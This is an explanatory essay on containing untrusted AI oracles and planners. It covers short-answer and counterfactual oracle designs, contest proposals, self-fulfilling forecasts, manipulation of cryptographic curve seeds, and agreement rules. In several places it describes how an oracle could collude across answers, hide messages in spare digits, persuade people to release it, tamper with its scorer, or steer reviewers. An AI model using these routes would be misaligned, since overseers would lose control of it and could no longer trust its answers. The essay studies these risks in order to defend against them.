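The danger is greatest when nobody can score the first half of the answer until the second half arrives, because people then read the complete message before either oracle receives its reward. If one of the 1,024 pairs would lead to the oracles' release, each can supply its half, and both gain. They don't need to communicate if both can work out which pair it is.

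Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to settle each reward separately. People run the first oracle, check its half, reward it and shut it down before they start the second. The first oracle then can't gain from what the second adds, so its best move is to give the correct half. People should also settle the second reward before they read the two halves together. Otherwise the second oracle could complete a dangerous message whenever the first half happened to fit. If only one pair were dangerous and all first halves were equally likely, that would happen one time in 32.

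This works only for questions that people can split into parts and check one part at a time. People usually can't check a password this way, because entering a correct half doesn't unlock anything.

For the same reason, a single oracle must be rewarded for each question separately. An oracle that maximises its total reward over many questions can coordinate its answers, just as many oracles working together can. One yes-or-no answer a day adds up to 20 bits in 20 days, enough to pick one sequence out of about a million. If the reward for each answer depends only on that answer, a reward-maximising oracle gains nothing by giving a worse answer today to prepare for tomorrow.

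It is less clear whether training would produce such an oracle. In the discussion under Armstrong's contest, Paul Christiano objected to the inference that a model won't manipulate people if manipulation doesn't raise its reward for the current episode. He wanted arguments about which models training would select. Another commenter, evhub, pointed out that a system that cares only about its own reward could look nearly identical in tests to one that cares equally about its copies' rewards. Their exchange concerned an oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, but the low-bandwidth design also relies on rewarding each answer separately. If the oracle has longer-term aims, the list still limits each answer, but separate rewards no longer prevent the oracle from giving answers that are dangerous in combination.

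### Tasks that fit a short list

The contest offered $1,000 in prizes and required entrants to say how long each episode would last and how people would calculate the reward, but many entries did not. Several contained questions such as which direction of AI safety research is best, without a list of directions to choose from. One entry was to ask whether to release an AI that its makers believed to be safe. The answer would be only yes or no, but a commenter in *Contest* saw no obvious way to reward a correct judgement and warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit."

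According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the prize for the best low-bandwidth question went jointly to William_S, for criticising plans, and Wei Dai, for predicting crime. William_S suggested that people with a plan for building a safe AI list possible lines of thought about what might be wrong with it. The oracle picks one, people pick another at random, and they spend a fixed period on both, then judge which was more useful. This suits the design well because the oracle only directs attention while people do the reasoning, and the worst answer on the list wastes some of their time. A hostile oracle could still steer them away from a fatal flaw, but they would be no worse off than if they had picked a poor topic themselves.

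In Wei Dai's crime question, the oracle must say where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or in preparation. The police search that place, and search more intrusively only if they find enough evidence. The reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. Evidence is easy to check, but the list of possible answers is long, because each answer consists of coordinates anywhere on Earth and a type of place, such as a basement. Dividing the world's land into squares ten metres across gives about 1.5 trillion squares, or 40 bits, before counting the types of place. The fixed format prevents the oracle from arguing or persuading, but the oracle can still choose whose home the police enter.

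Wei Dai also suggested asking for the most serious bug in a computer program, with each answer giving a location in the code and a type of bug. Experts then search that spot. A false lead does little harm, and a real bug is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed to it.

Other entries show that a list of harmless items can allow dangerous answers. James Miller proposed that the oracle choose up to seven elements or compounds and a percentage for each. People would try to make the material and auction the rights to it, and the oracle's reward would rise with the price. Donald Hobson replied that the oracle could invent something obviously dangerous, so that governments would bid to keep it from one another. Even without compounds, choosing seven of the 118 known elements, in whole percentages that add up to 100, allows about 66 bits. A single answer can therefore combine safe components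 into something dangerous, just as several safe answers can be dangerous together.

One entry in *Contest* aims to stop the oracle's answer from influencing the people who judge it. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments, but a computer program hides the ranking and picks three of the experiments at random. People run those three, and experts rank them by how much they learned from each. The oracle scores only if its ranking of the three agrees with theirs. Afterwards, the program reveals the ten experiments the oracle ranked highest, in random order.

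This removes the risk that researchers work harder on an experiment because the oracle recommended it. But people will act on the oracle's ten favourites, and the score hardly depends on those, because the chance that any of them is among the three tested is about 0.003%. An oracle with some other aim could rank the rest honestly, fill the top ten with any experiments it chose, and lose almost none of its score. Choosing ten experiments from a million also takes about 178 bits, so the output is far from low-bandwidth. Funding the oracle's choice and one random alternative would test the recommendation itself, but without the blinding.

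Some tasks have a good list of possible answers but no reliable way to judge the one chosen. One entrant wanted the oracle to pick the paragraph in a set of AI safety proposals that most deserved further work, and to be rewarded according to how researchers rated their progress after, say, three months. The entrant admitted that this would reward apparent insight rather than real insight. As in the experiments on models trained for approval, the judge's mistakes become part of what the system aims for.

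### Who writes the list

In the example with 1,048,576 feasible plans, narrowing them to a list of 32 takes 15 bits of selection, and the oracle's choice from that list adds at most 5 bits. The people who write the list therefore do most of the selecting, and they gain some of the power that the design takes from the oracle.

Whoever writes the list can steer even a perfectly honest oracle if they can predict its answer. An official who wants the hospital in the north can list only northern sites. If that would look suspicious, he can list his favourite northern site along with 31 others that he knows will score worse. The oracle then correctly picks his favourite, and the result looks more impartial than if he had proposed it himself.

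The prison question has this weakness too. The oracle would predict which of several companies will have the lowest rate of reoffending among released prisoners, weighted by the harm done, and its answer would be scored after eight years. Whoever chooses the companies on the list, and leaves their treatment of prisoners out of the score, determines much of the outcome before the oracle answers.

Letting another AI draft the options undoes the restriction. An entrant in *Contest* proposed that three oracles with unlimited output each draft an international agreement, and that a low-bandwidth oracle choose among the drafts. The choice carries only 1.6 bits, but the drafts can contain anything. People would therefore have to check them as carefully as plans from any other untrusted planner.

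Human drafters can share the power among themselves. Several people with opposing interests could each add options, or anyone could add one before the oracle answers. The list could also be a random sample from a large public pool, so that nobody controls which options compete with the one they favour. These measures work only if someone has thought of a good option, so they can't produce a cancer cure that nobody has thought of. One entrant who had wanted an oracle to create a work promoting life-extension research later suggested that people commission several screenplays and let the oracle rank them. This would keep the oracle from hiding messages in the script, but the entrant accepted that the film might have less effect. A short list is most useful when people can produce plenty of good options but can't tell which is best, as with research projects.

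## An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers leaves it little to choose from. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a second design, the counterfactual oracle, which can answer at any length. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

### Scoring the answers that nobody sees

Someone asks the oracle for the value of a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives a number *o*. A random draw that the oracle can't influence then determines what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure" instead, in which an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true value of *F* and scores the oracle on how close it came.

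The reward is *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*). The factor *I*_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of *F*. A common example is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

To find the oracle's best answer, write E for the erasure and E(…) for an expected value:

E(reward) = Pr(E) × E(*S*(*F*, *o*) | E) + (1 − Pr(E)) × 0

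The last term is zero whatever the oracle says. The probability of erasure multiplies the score of every answer by the same number, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. That leaves the expected score after an erasure, which for the squared error is

E(*S*(*F*, *o*) | E) = −Var(*F* | E) − (E(*F* | E) − *o*)²

Since nobody reads an erased answer, *o* can't change *F*, and the variance and the expected value are both fixed. The oracle can only affect the last term, which it makes zero by answering *o* = E(*F* | E). This is the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer.

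Other proper scoring rules give the same result. Armstrong and O'Rourke build them from a strictly convex curve *g*, with *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). The expected score is then the height at E(*F* | E) of the tangent to the curve at *o*. Because the curve is strictly convex, the tangent lies below it everywhere except at *o*, so the expected score is highest when *o* equals E(*F* | E).

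The oracle gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade people to release it. If people read the message, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero, and if the message is erased, they never see it.

### Companies whose investors read the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody reads the forecast. If people do read it, each company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to forecast the profits from the erased episodes alone. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the ones where people read the forecast, because reading it changed the profits.

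Suppose a company's profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast. If people read a forecast of 6, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast *f* that people read is correct if *f* = 4.2 + 0.6*f*, which gives *f* = 10.5.

| Forecast that people read | Resulting profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6, while an oracle scored on the profit after publication forecasts 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's forecast still raises the profit by 1.8, but that increase does not raise the oracle's score. A forecast of 10.5 would lower its score, because after an erasure the forecast would be 4.5 too high.

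The experiment confirms that training on erased answers leads the network to predict the value that occurs when nobody reads the forecast. It doesn't show that a capable system would also answer as if it had no readers, because this network's only input was which company it was forecasting.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasts that change their own outcomes, like the short-list oracle's stock picks, are examples of "performative prediction", the subject of the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). The goal of much of this field is the opposite of erasure: models that are accurate in the world their own predictions create. The table shows one way to achieve this. A forecaster that starts at 6 and repeatedly changes its forecast to match the last result moves to 7.8, then 8.88, and approaches 10.5.

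That company has only one self-confirming forecast, so an oracle that looks for one has nothing to choose. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with three such forecasts. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, the startup gets little money or effort, and its chance of success really is 0.1. Announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 true, and 0.8 also confirms itself, though only precariously.

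Scoring the oracle on what happens doesn't determine which probability it gives. Under the squared-error rule, a self-confirming probability *p* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. The oracle therefore has 1 bit of choice between 0.1 and 0.9, and its choice largely determines whether the company survives. When the penalties differ, the rule favours whichever future is easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider this dangerous because the most predictable worlds may be ones without people.

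Erasure removes this choice. In Heitzig's numerical version, the startup's chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle would report 0.4. But once people read that, the chance falls to 0.31. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who asks a question intends to read the reply. This matters more to an investor, who needs to know what will happen after everyone has read the forecast, than to someone trying to prevent an accident, who needs to know what will happen without a warning.

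Some evidence suggests that people make predictions come true. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice in five rounds and learned after each one what an AI had predicted. The AI never updated its predictions, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people's behaviour changed. The effect is harder to isolate outside the laboratory, because donors and journalists who follow prediction markets also follow polls and news. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), the size of the markets' own influence is still an open question.

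### Answers that score equally well

A counterfactual oracle has exactly one best answer when the question asks for a single number, but other questions can have several. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a reward for naming the most likely value of a variable along with its probability. If two values are equally likely, they earn the same expected reward, and the reward doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

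Near-ties are more common than exact ties. Suppose an oracle forecasts a profit to six decimal places, although nobody could predict it more closely than to within about 1. Changing the last three digits adds less than a millionth of a point to an unavoidable penalty of about 1, and those digits can carry 1,000 different messages, or about 10 bits. An oracle that only maximized its reward would not accept even that small a loss, but training may not be precise enough to produce such an oracle. Rounding removes the problem for numerical answers but can't be applied to long text.

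### Getting plans out of a forecaster

The automatic system must be able to score the answer afterwards. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been erased unread. Most plans don't have a result that a machine can look up, and people learn a plan's result only by carrying it out.

A city council could still ask the oracle to forecast the average patient's travel time for each of its forty hospital sites. After an erasure, the council would draw a site at random, build there, and let the system score the forecast for that site. Otherwise the council would read all forty forecasts and choose for itself. If erasures happen 1% of the time, each forecast has a 1-in-4,000 chance of being scored. The oracle then has a reason to make all forty accurate, but the council must accept a randomly chosen site one time in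 a hundred. Armstrong suggested a similar scheme for research projects, in which two randomly chosen teams would receive a year's funding after an erasure.

Reading such forecasts may do less harm than reading a forecast of what the council will build. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that if a forecast doesn't affect the outcome of a given action, only one forecast of that outcome is correct. The forecasts may change which site the council picks, but they hardly affect how long the journey to a given site takes. The council might therefore skip the erasure and score the oracle only on the chosen site. But nobody would then check the forecasts for the other thirty-nine, so an oracle that preferred one site could describe the rest as far worse than they are. The random draw guards against this.

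These questions produce forecasts about plans that people have already written. To get new plans, people can ask the oracle what they would have written themselves. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the best entries for this design did this, and that Wei Dai won the prize. In one of his entries, the oracle predicts the highest-ranked posts on an AI safety research forum during some future period. When the prediction is erased, researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles them. Otherwise, they can read the predicted posts early. In another entry, the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend doing next, and people then do it.

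The council could likewise ask for the plan that its own staff would write after a year's work. It would still have to pay for the year's work whenever an answer was erased, but otherwise it would save the time. The plan would be about as good as the staff's own work, with the same blind spots, and would probably contain fewer surprises than a plan the oracle had designed to succeed.

The oracle still has a choice of site, though. If the staff would be equally likely to pick any of the forty sites, half of which are northern, a northern plan and a southern plan are expected to resemble the staff's plan equally closely, so the oracle's reward doesn't determine which half of the city gets the hospital. The council could instead ask for the probability that the staff would pick each site, a question with a single best answer under a proper scoring rule. It could then use those probabilities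 to draw a site at random itself.

Asking an oracle what people would have approved is less useful. It could speed up review by predicting whether the council would approve a draft after studying it for a month. But somebody would still have to write the draft, and the oracle would predict approval for a contaminated site whenever the council's survey would miss the contamination.

### Whether training produces such an oracle

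Like the short-list design, this one needs an oracle that optimizes only for its reward on the current question. A reader asked in the comments on *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the two designs, whether this simply assumes the AI will "play nice". The reply was that people can define the reward that way and train the oracle accordingly.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the design's benefit in machine-learning terms. People select the training episodes at random after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't tell from a question whether its answer will be used for training. Training questions therefore look just like the questions whose answers people use, and good behaviour on training questions should carry over to the others.

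A commenter there used an imaginary training method to show how a model could still acquire longer-term aims. The method scrambles the model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. After a long time, the surviving model is likely to be one that succeeds in every future episode, perhaps by arranging to get easier questions. No one rewards it for looking ahead, but models that don't look ahead are more likely to be scrambled. Another commenter replied that most common methods are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly. Others thought that such methods could still produce a model with longer-term aims if such models are simpler or easier for training to find.

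Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem. The scoring system is a physical machine, and the oracle might tamper with it. Isolating the answer and scoring it with a very simple calculation makes tampering harder. But a model that aims for accuracy and a model that aims for a high score from the machine behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper.

Training mostly on historical data would require fewer new questions, since at an erasure rate of 1% the oracle must answer about 50,000 questions to produce 500 training episodes. But Rubi and Johannes point out that the oracle's answers had no influence on past events, so historical data can't show whether it has learned to predict what happens when its answer is read or what happens when it isn't. They know of no training method that makes an oracle reliably ignore its own influence. They do see some reason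 to expect honest reports, because finding the highest-scoring answer takes extra calculation that brings no benefit when answers don't affect outcomes. Training may therefore favour the simpler habit of reporting the estimate.

### Other oracles and other writers

An erasure hides only one oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will read its own answer but people will still read the other oracle's.

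Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company with an unread profit of 6, and people react to whichever forecast they see. If one oracle's answer is erased, people can still read the other's, and the profit is 4.2 plus 0.6 times that forecast. Each oracle's best answer is therefore 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. The two agree only at 10.5, or 10.4 if each has a separate 1% chance of erasure. This is almost exactly the self-confirming forecast that erasure was meant to avoid. With the startup, two such oracles could again settle on 0.1 or 0.9.

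One developer can cause the same problem by asking an erased question again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting it to a second oracle, but Rubi and Johannes expect that people who need an answer will rephrase the question and ask again. A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all later answers will be erased too. But with a 1% erasure rate, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million, and the oracle would be predicting how people behave after repeated refusals. The reply recommended making erasures rarer instead. Competing developers could share one random draw, so that all their oracles' answers are erased together, but they would have to know about one another and cooperate.

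The world in which nobody reads the answer may also contain other dangerous systems. Suppose researchers ask for next year's best forum posts, and a hostile AI would take over during that year and write them. An accurate oracle would reproduce the AI's text even if the oracle had no bad motive, and people would read it now. One contest entrant concluded that people shouldn't use counterfactual oracles with long answers at all, because the danger grows with the risk of a hostile AI.

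A reply called this too categorical. Nobody reads the oracle's prediction in the world where the hostile AI writes the posts, so the AI gains nothing there by planting a message. It would have to plant one for the sake of a different world, in which people do read the prediction. Some AI systems might reason that way, but that is a further assumption. Short forecasting periods and a private forum would reduce the risk. The original objection doesn't apply to a forecast of one rounded number, which has little room for a message.

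### Designs that let people read the answer

More recent proposals try to remove the incentive to steer without hiding any answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from a fixed dataset and gets no feedback on the effects of its answers. It can estimate what would happen if people read an answer of 0.1, or one of 0.9. When several answers would each prove accurate if people read them, separate code picks one by written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as a preference for the safer outcome.

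The choice between 0.1 and 0.9 then lies with the people who write the criteria. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the proof relies on assumptions about training that they support with arguments rather than experiments. The proof also covers only a single predictor, and they leave interactions between several predictors to future work.

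Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of picking one. Readers might act on any part of the set, so he requires that whichever part they adopt, the resulting probability is still in the set. Every probability in the set must also be one that would result from readers adopting some part of it. Many sets may qualify, and the oracle reports the smallest, so it has no choice about which to report.

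For the startup, suppose the answer must be an unbroken range, and a range never provokes a reaction outside those its single values would provoke. The smallest qualifying answer is then 0.1 to 0.4, where 0.1 is the chance if the oracle says nothing and 0.4 is the value that repeated asking would reach from there. Heitzig also offers a rule that includes every self-confirming value, which gives 0.1 to 0.9. This range treats the good and bad outcomes alike, but the founder learns very little from it.

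Somebody must pick one of these rules before the oracle answers, and Heitzig calls this "a real modelling decision". The calculation also needs an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer. People react only to the answer they receive, so the other estimates remain untested, and how to make them is an open problem on Heitzig's list.

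## Constants in cryptographic standards and outputs that leave no choice

Somebody has to choose a rule like Heitzig's. Cryptographers have argued over a similar problem since the late 1990s, because their standards contain fixed numbers that one party picks and everyone else has to trust.

Elliptic-curve cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public line. Both use the same curve, *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b* with all arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, and the same point *P* on it. Each computer picks a secret number, multiplies *P* by it, and sends the other the result. An eavesdropper who could recover the secret number from this result could read the traffic, but on a good curve no known method is fast enough. Most users share a few standard curves, so whoever proposes a standard curve chooses *a*, *b* and *p* for everyone who uses it.

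The public reviews the proposed curve by testing it for known weaknesses. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) tried a million curves over one 224-bit prime and found 32 that passed the strictest form of the two hardest tests. That is about one in 30,000, but the curve's coefficient *b* can take about 2²²⁴ values, so roughly 2²⁰⁹ acceptable curves remain for that prime alone.

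If all the curves that pass review are equally secure, it makes no difference which one the proposer picks. But suppose he secretly knows of a weakness that affects a small fraction of them. In *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), Bernstein and Tanja Lange calculate his chances with the same formula that applies to a planner looking for a reviewer's mistakes. If one curve in a million is weak, a proposer with 20 bits of free choice has a 65% chance of finding a weak one, and two more bits raise this to 98%. He would be steering through reviewer error, since nobody would accept the curve if they knew about the weakness.

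### The seeds of the NIST curves

The best-known dispute concerns curves that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA) came to supply them. In 1997 mathematicians announced a fast attack on a rare class of curves. A standards committee feared that other classes might also be vulnerable, so it decided to include randomly generated curves, which were unlikely to belong to any special class. Checking a random curve meant counting its points, which was still very difficult, and the NSA's representative offered to provide suitable curves.

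For each curve, the NSA supplied a 160-bit number called a seed. SHA-1, a hash function that scrambles its input and is hard to reverse, turned the seed into a number that determined *b*. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and one standard described this check as proof that the curve was random. SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, part of a website on which Bernstein and Lange rate curves, points out that the check proves only that *b* came from the seed, not where the seed came from. The cryptographer Mike Scott objected in 1999 that if one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could try a million seeds and publish one that produced a weak curve.

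Bernstein and colleagues showed how little computing such a search needs. As a harmless stand-in for a weakness, they looked for a curve whose coefficient *b* began with the eight hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, as about one value in four billion does. They hashed one seed after another with a newer hash function on 41 graphics processors, and within seven hours they had found a matching curve that also passed the public tests.

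Nobody has shown that the NIST curves are weak, and Bernstein and colleagues do not claim that anyone manipulated them. Koblitz and Menezes consider manipulation unlikely, partly because the NSA would have had little reason to promote a weakness that other countries' mathematicians could discover and use against Americans. Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, adds that the class of weak curves would have to be very large for a search in the 1990s to find one, and that outsiders would probably have noticed such a class within 25 years. Scott himself later wrote on the company MIRACL's website that he thought naivety was a more likely explanation than malice.

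According to Valsorda, the seeds were reportedly hashes of English sentences such as "Jerry deserves a raise", written by Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who later forgot the exact words. Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original sentences, but recovering them wouldn't settle the matter completely, because someone who writes a sentence in ten parts, with four acceptable versions of each, has about a million sentences to choose from.

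There is stronger evidence of a back door in another standard, Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers that used two unexplained points, *P* and *Q*. Anyone who knew the number *k* for which *Q* = *kP* could defeat it. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that leaked documents showed the NSA had built in such a back door. Koblitz and Menezes explain that the agency could have picked *k* first and calculated *Q* from it, which takes no search. Users could generate their own points, but not if they wanted official validation of their software.

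### Procedures that each sound natural

Brainpool, a German consortium, tried to remove the suspicion in 2005 by taking its seeds from the digits of π and *e*. Cryptographers call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" because nobody can choose their digits, but Brainpool still chose which constants to use, along with the hash function and everything else in the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues counted the alternatives that a proposer could justify in one sentence.

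| Decision | Options they used |
|---|---|
| Well-known constant, such as π, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| Which digits to start from, and whether to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter that steps through candidates | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Order in which to store the bytes | 2 |
| How to get separate seeds for *a* and *b* | 8 |

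Each of these decisions offers at most a few dozen options, but together they give about a million procedures, or 20 bits. The group ran them all on a computer cluster. In the first pass, they stopped each procedure after 8,000 candidates. This covered over eight billion curves, and more than 260,000 of them passed the tests. The group estimated that also varying the prime and the type of curve would give more than a billion procedures.

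This time they wanted the digits BADA55 to appear anywhere in *a*. That happens in about one in 136,000 curves, so about eight of the million procedures should produce it. They picked one and wrote a justification for it, presenting it as simpler than Brainpool's method. The procedure used the latest hash function at its highest security level, a standard prime and cos(1). Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, noted that this example demonstrates only about 17 bits of freedom, not 20.

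The count also depends on what the public would accept. The group inferred this from constants that earlier designers had used without drawing complaints, and didn't test it on anyone. They do report that people who see one such procedure find it very hard to imagine that there could be a million others.

### A rule that permits one answer

The usual remedy is a canonical output, the only one that satisfies a rule fixed in advance. For a curve, the rule might be to take the smallest positive *b* that meets published criteria. The designers then have no seed or hash function to choose, and anyone can repeat the search and get the same number. SafeCurves calls a process "fully rigid" if its designers explain every step.

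A proposer who writes the rule can still choose among rules by asking for a different security level, type of prime or type of curve, and each choice gives a different smallest number. Bernstein and colleagues counted 294,912 defensible combinations. If users also insist on the fastest curve, most of the arguments for other choices fail, and fewer than 960 candidates remain. The last column shows the chance that at least one of the available curves has a weakness that affects one curve in a million, if the weakness is unrelated to the choices in the rule.

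| Rule | Versions a proposer could defend | Bits | Chance that one gives a weak curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash a well-known constant | about 1,050,000 | 20.0 | 65% |
| Take the smallest coefficient | 294,912 | 18.2 | 26% |
| Take the fastest curve | under 960 | under 9.9 | under 0.1% |
| Follow a single rule set by somebody else | 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |

In the last row, the rule must come from someone who doesn't share the proposer's aims. A proposer can try 294,912 rules in private and then announce the one whose result he wants, so announcing a rule before running it is not enough. The rule should also come before the proposer puts forward a curve, because a committee that has seen the curve may unintentionally write criteria that fit it. A committee can also add an input that nobody could have known when it fixed the rule, such as the next lottery draw, but the output is then a random selection.

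An independent committee still has to decide on criteria, and small decisions can change the result. Bernstein's Curve25519, a widely used curve, has the constant 486,662. The smaller values 358,990 and 464,586 met nearly all of its criteria, but were excluded by a further requirement meant to rule out what SafeCurves describes as a theoretical possibility. Without that requirement, the constant would have been 358,990. The reason for the requirement is public, and there is no sign that anyone wanted 486,662.

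SafeCurves predicts that public research will converge on the right criteria. That research hasn't converged on one curve, since SafeCurves rates three curves over primes of about 383 bits as fully rigid. Valsorda thinks rigidity is overrated because "there is no such thing as an objectively best choice". Bernstein and colleagues likewise say they know of no proposal that reduces the options to one curve.

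A canonical output doesn't protect against bad luck. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom* observed that small coefficients help persuade others that nobody searched for a bad curve, but do nothing to avoid a weakness that nobody has discovered. If small coefficients caused a weakness, a rule that favors them would select a weak curve every time. The committee that wanted random curves in 1997 was trying to avoid that kind of risk.

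### Checking that an output is the canonical one

To confirm that a curve was the first to pass the tests, and not just that it passes, a user must also test every earlier candidate. In a second example by Bernstein and colleagues, the first curve to pass came after about 28,000 others. Testing them all would take a single processor core about 32 hours, assuming about four seconds per curve, the rate in one of their other experiments. This is tedious, but any user who cares could easily do it.

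Even so, few users seem to check. When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure, it produced Brainpool's published curves only at the largest size. A document published a few years later described a slightly different procedure that did produce them. Bernstein and colleagues found no mention of the discrepancy in Brainpool's own documents. It looks like a mistake rather than a trick, but a proposer who departed from the procedure on purpose might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

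Some plans can follow such a rule. Suppose the city has 500 plots of land, 40 of them acceptable for the hospital, and the council promises to build on the acceptable plot with the lowest number in the land registry. If the numbers have nothing to do with suitability, the council should find an acceptable plot after examining about 12. The planner then has no choice of site, and anybody who doubts the result can examine the plots the council rejected.

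Taking the first site in the registry means the council will probably not get the best one. If the quality of the forty sites is normally distributed, the best is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, while the first in the registry is on average no better than any other. The council could instead rank the sites by estimated cost and take the cheapest, but a planner that supplies the estimates can change the order.

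The registry rule also makes wrongful refusals useful to the planner. Under ordinary review, when the council refuses a good site by mistake, that site is simply lost. Under the registry rule, the planner can get the third acceptable site chosen by persuading the council that the first two have problems. It can do this without recommending anything, and all its objections will look like caution.

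A plan written in ordinary language is far harder to treat this way. A page of 2,000 letters and spaces can contain about 10²⁸⁶³ different texts. Nearly all are gibberish, but nobody could find all the sensible plans that come before a given one alphabetically, let alone judge them. The plan-counting tool Planalyst suggests that a program could sometimes rule out earlier plans without listing them, but only when the problem is exactly defined.

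An easier check is to publish the planner's choice and pay anyone who finds an earlier acceptable plan. One such plan disproves the claim that the planner chose the first acceptable one, however many candidates there are. But the council probably wanted the planner because it is better at finding plans than everyone else, so an earlier plan may exist even if nobody finds one.

### Fixed formats

The council could also require the planner to submit every proposal on a form, with boxes for the site, number of beds, contractor and opening date. The planner could then no longer choose among a million drafts that differ only in wording, or use the wording to persuade or to hide a message. But if the form allows forty sites, five contractors and four layouts, the planner still has 800 plans to choose from, or 9.6 bits. Because these are the choices that affect the city, the range of possible outcomes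 stays almost as wide, even though the form has removed most of the bits.

A form makes other remedies easier to apply, because the council can list and order the 800 combinations and tell whether two planners have proposed the same one. The council must still decide which boxes to include. If the form has no box for bus routes, whoever carries out the plan will choose them later, possibly without review.

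### Planners that have to agree

Another possible rule is to act only when independent planners give the same answer. This works well for arithmetic, where two people who make no mistakes must agree, but when there are many good answers, honest planners will usually disagree. For example, two planners that each pick at random among forty sites match 2.5% of the time.

How much this protects the council depends on what happens after a disagreement. Suppose one planner is honest and considers all forty sites equally good, while the other wants one particular site. Three other sites are contaminated, which the council's survey would miss, but the honest planner recognises them and never proposes them. The public order in the last two rules is unrelated to the second planner's wishes.

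| Rule | Chance that the second planner gets its favourite good site | Chance that it gets a contaminated site approved |
|---|---|---|
| Each names one site, and the council builds only if they match | 2.5% | 0% |
| The same, but they repeat until they match | 100% | 0% |
| Each lists sites, and the council takes the first in a public order that is on both lists | 100% | 0% |
| The same, but the site need be on only one list | 2.5% | 7% |

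If the planners repeat the process until they name the same site, the second planner can decide the outcome by naming its favourite every time. After about forty rounds, on average, the honest planner will happen to name that site too. Requiring a site to be on both planners' lists has the same effect, because the second planner can list only its favourite. With a single round, the second planner can't choose the site, but 97.5% of the time the process produces no plan, and the second planner may find that just as good.

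The last rule prevents this because neither planner can remove a site from the other's list. But the second planner can add all three contaminated sites, and there is a 3/43 chance that one of them comes first in the public order. Requiring agreement is good at keeping out bad plans that one planner recognises, but it can let one planner control the choice among good ones. Accepting sites from either list prevents that control but can let bad plans in.

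All these figures assume that the honest planner shares no preferences with the other planner. AI planners often share habits, as the agents that analysed the trading records did. Nearly all the agents running on OpenAI models measured volume in shares, so agreement between two of them would be very weak evidence that shares were the better measure.

Agreement between planners is most useful when the question has a single correct answer. The council could ask both planners for the lowest-numbered plot that meets its written criteria. If they name different plots, the council examines the lower-numbered one. If that plot is acceptable, the other planner was wrong, and the council doesn't need to examine the plots in between. One competent and honest planner is then enough to expose a rival that skips an earlier good site. The honest planner must also be able to explain what is wrong with any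 lower-numbered plot its rival names, or the rival could win by naming a contaminated one.

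## Drawing acceptable plans at random from an untrusted optimizer

Requiring the council to build on the first acceptable plot in the land registry leaves the planner no choice of site, but it doesn't favor better sites. Drawing at random from the better plans would also take the choice away from the planner. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), described an AI system that works this way and called it a quantilizer.

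### A random draw from the top of a trusted distribution

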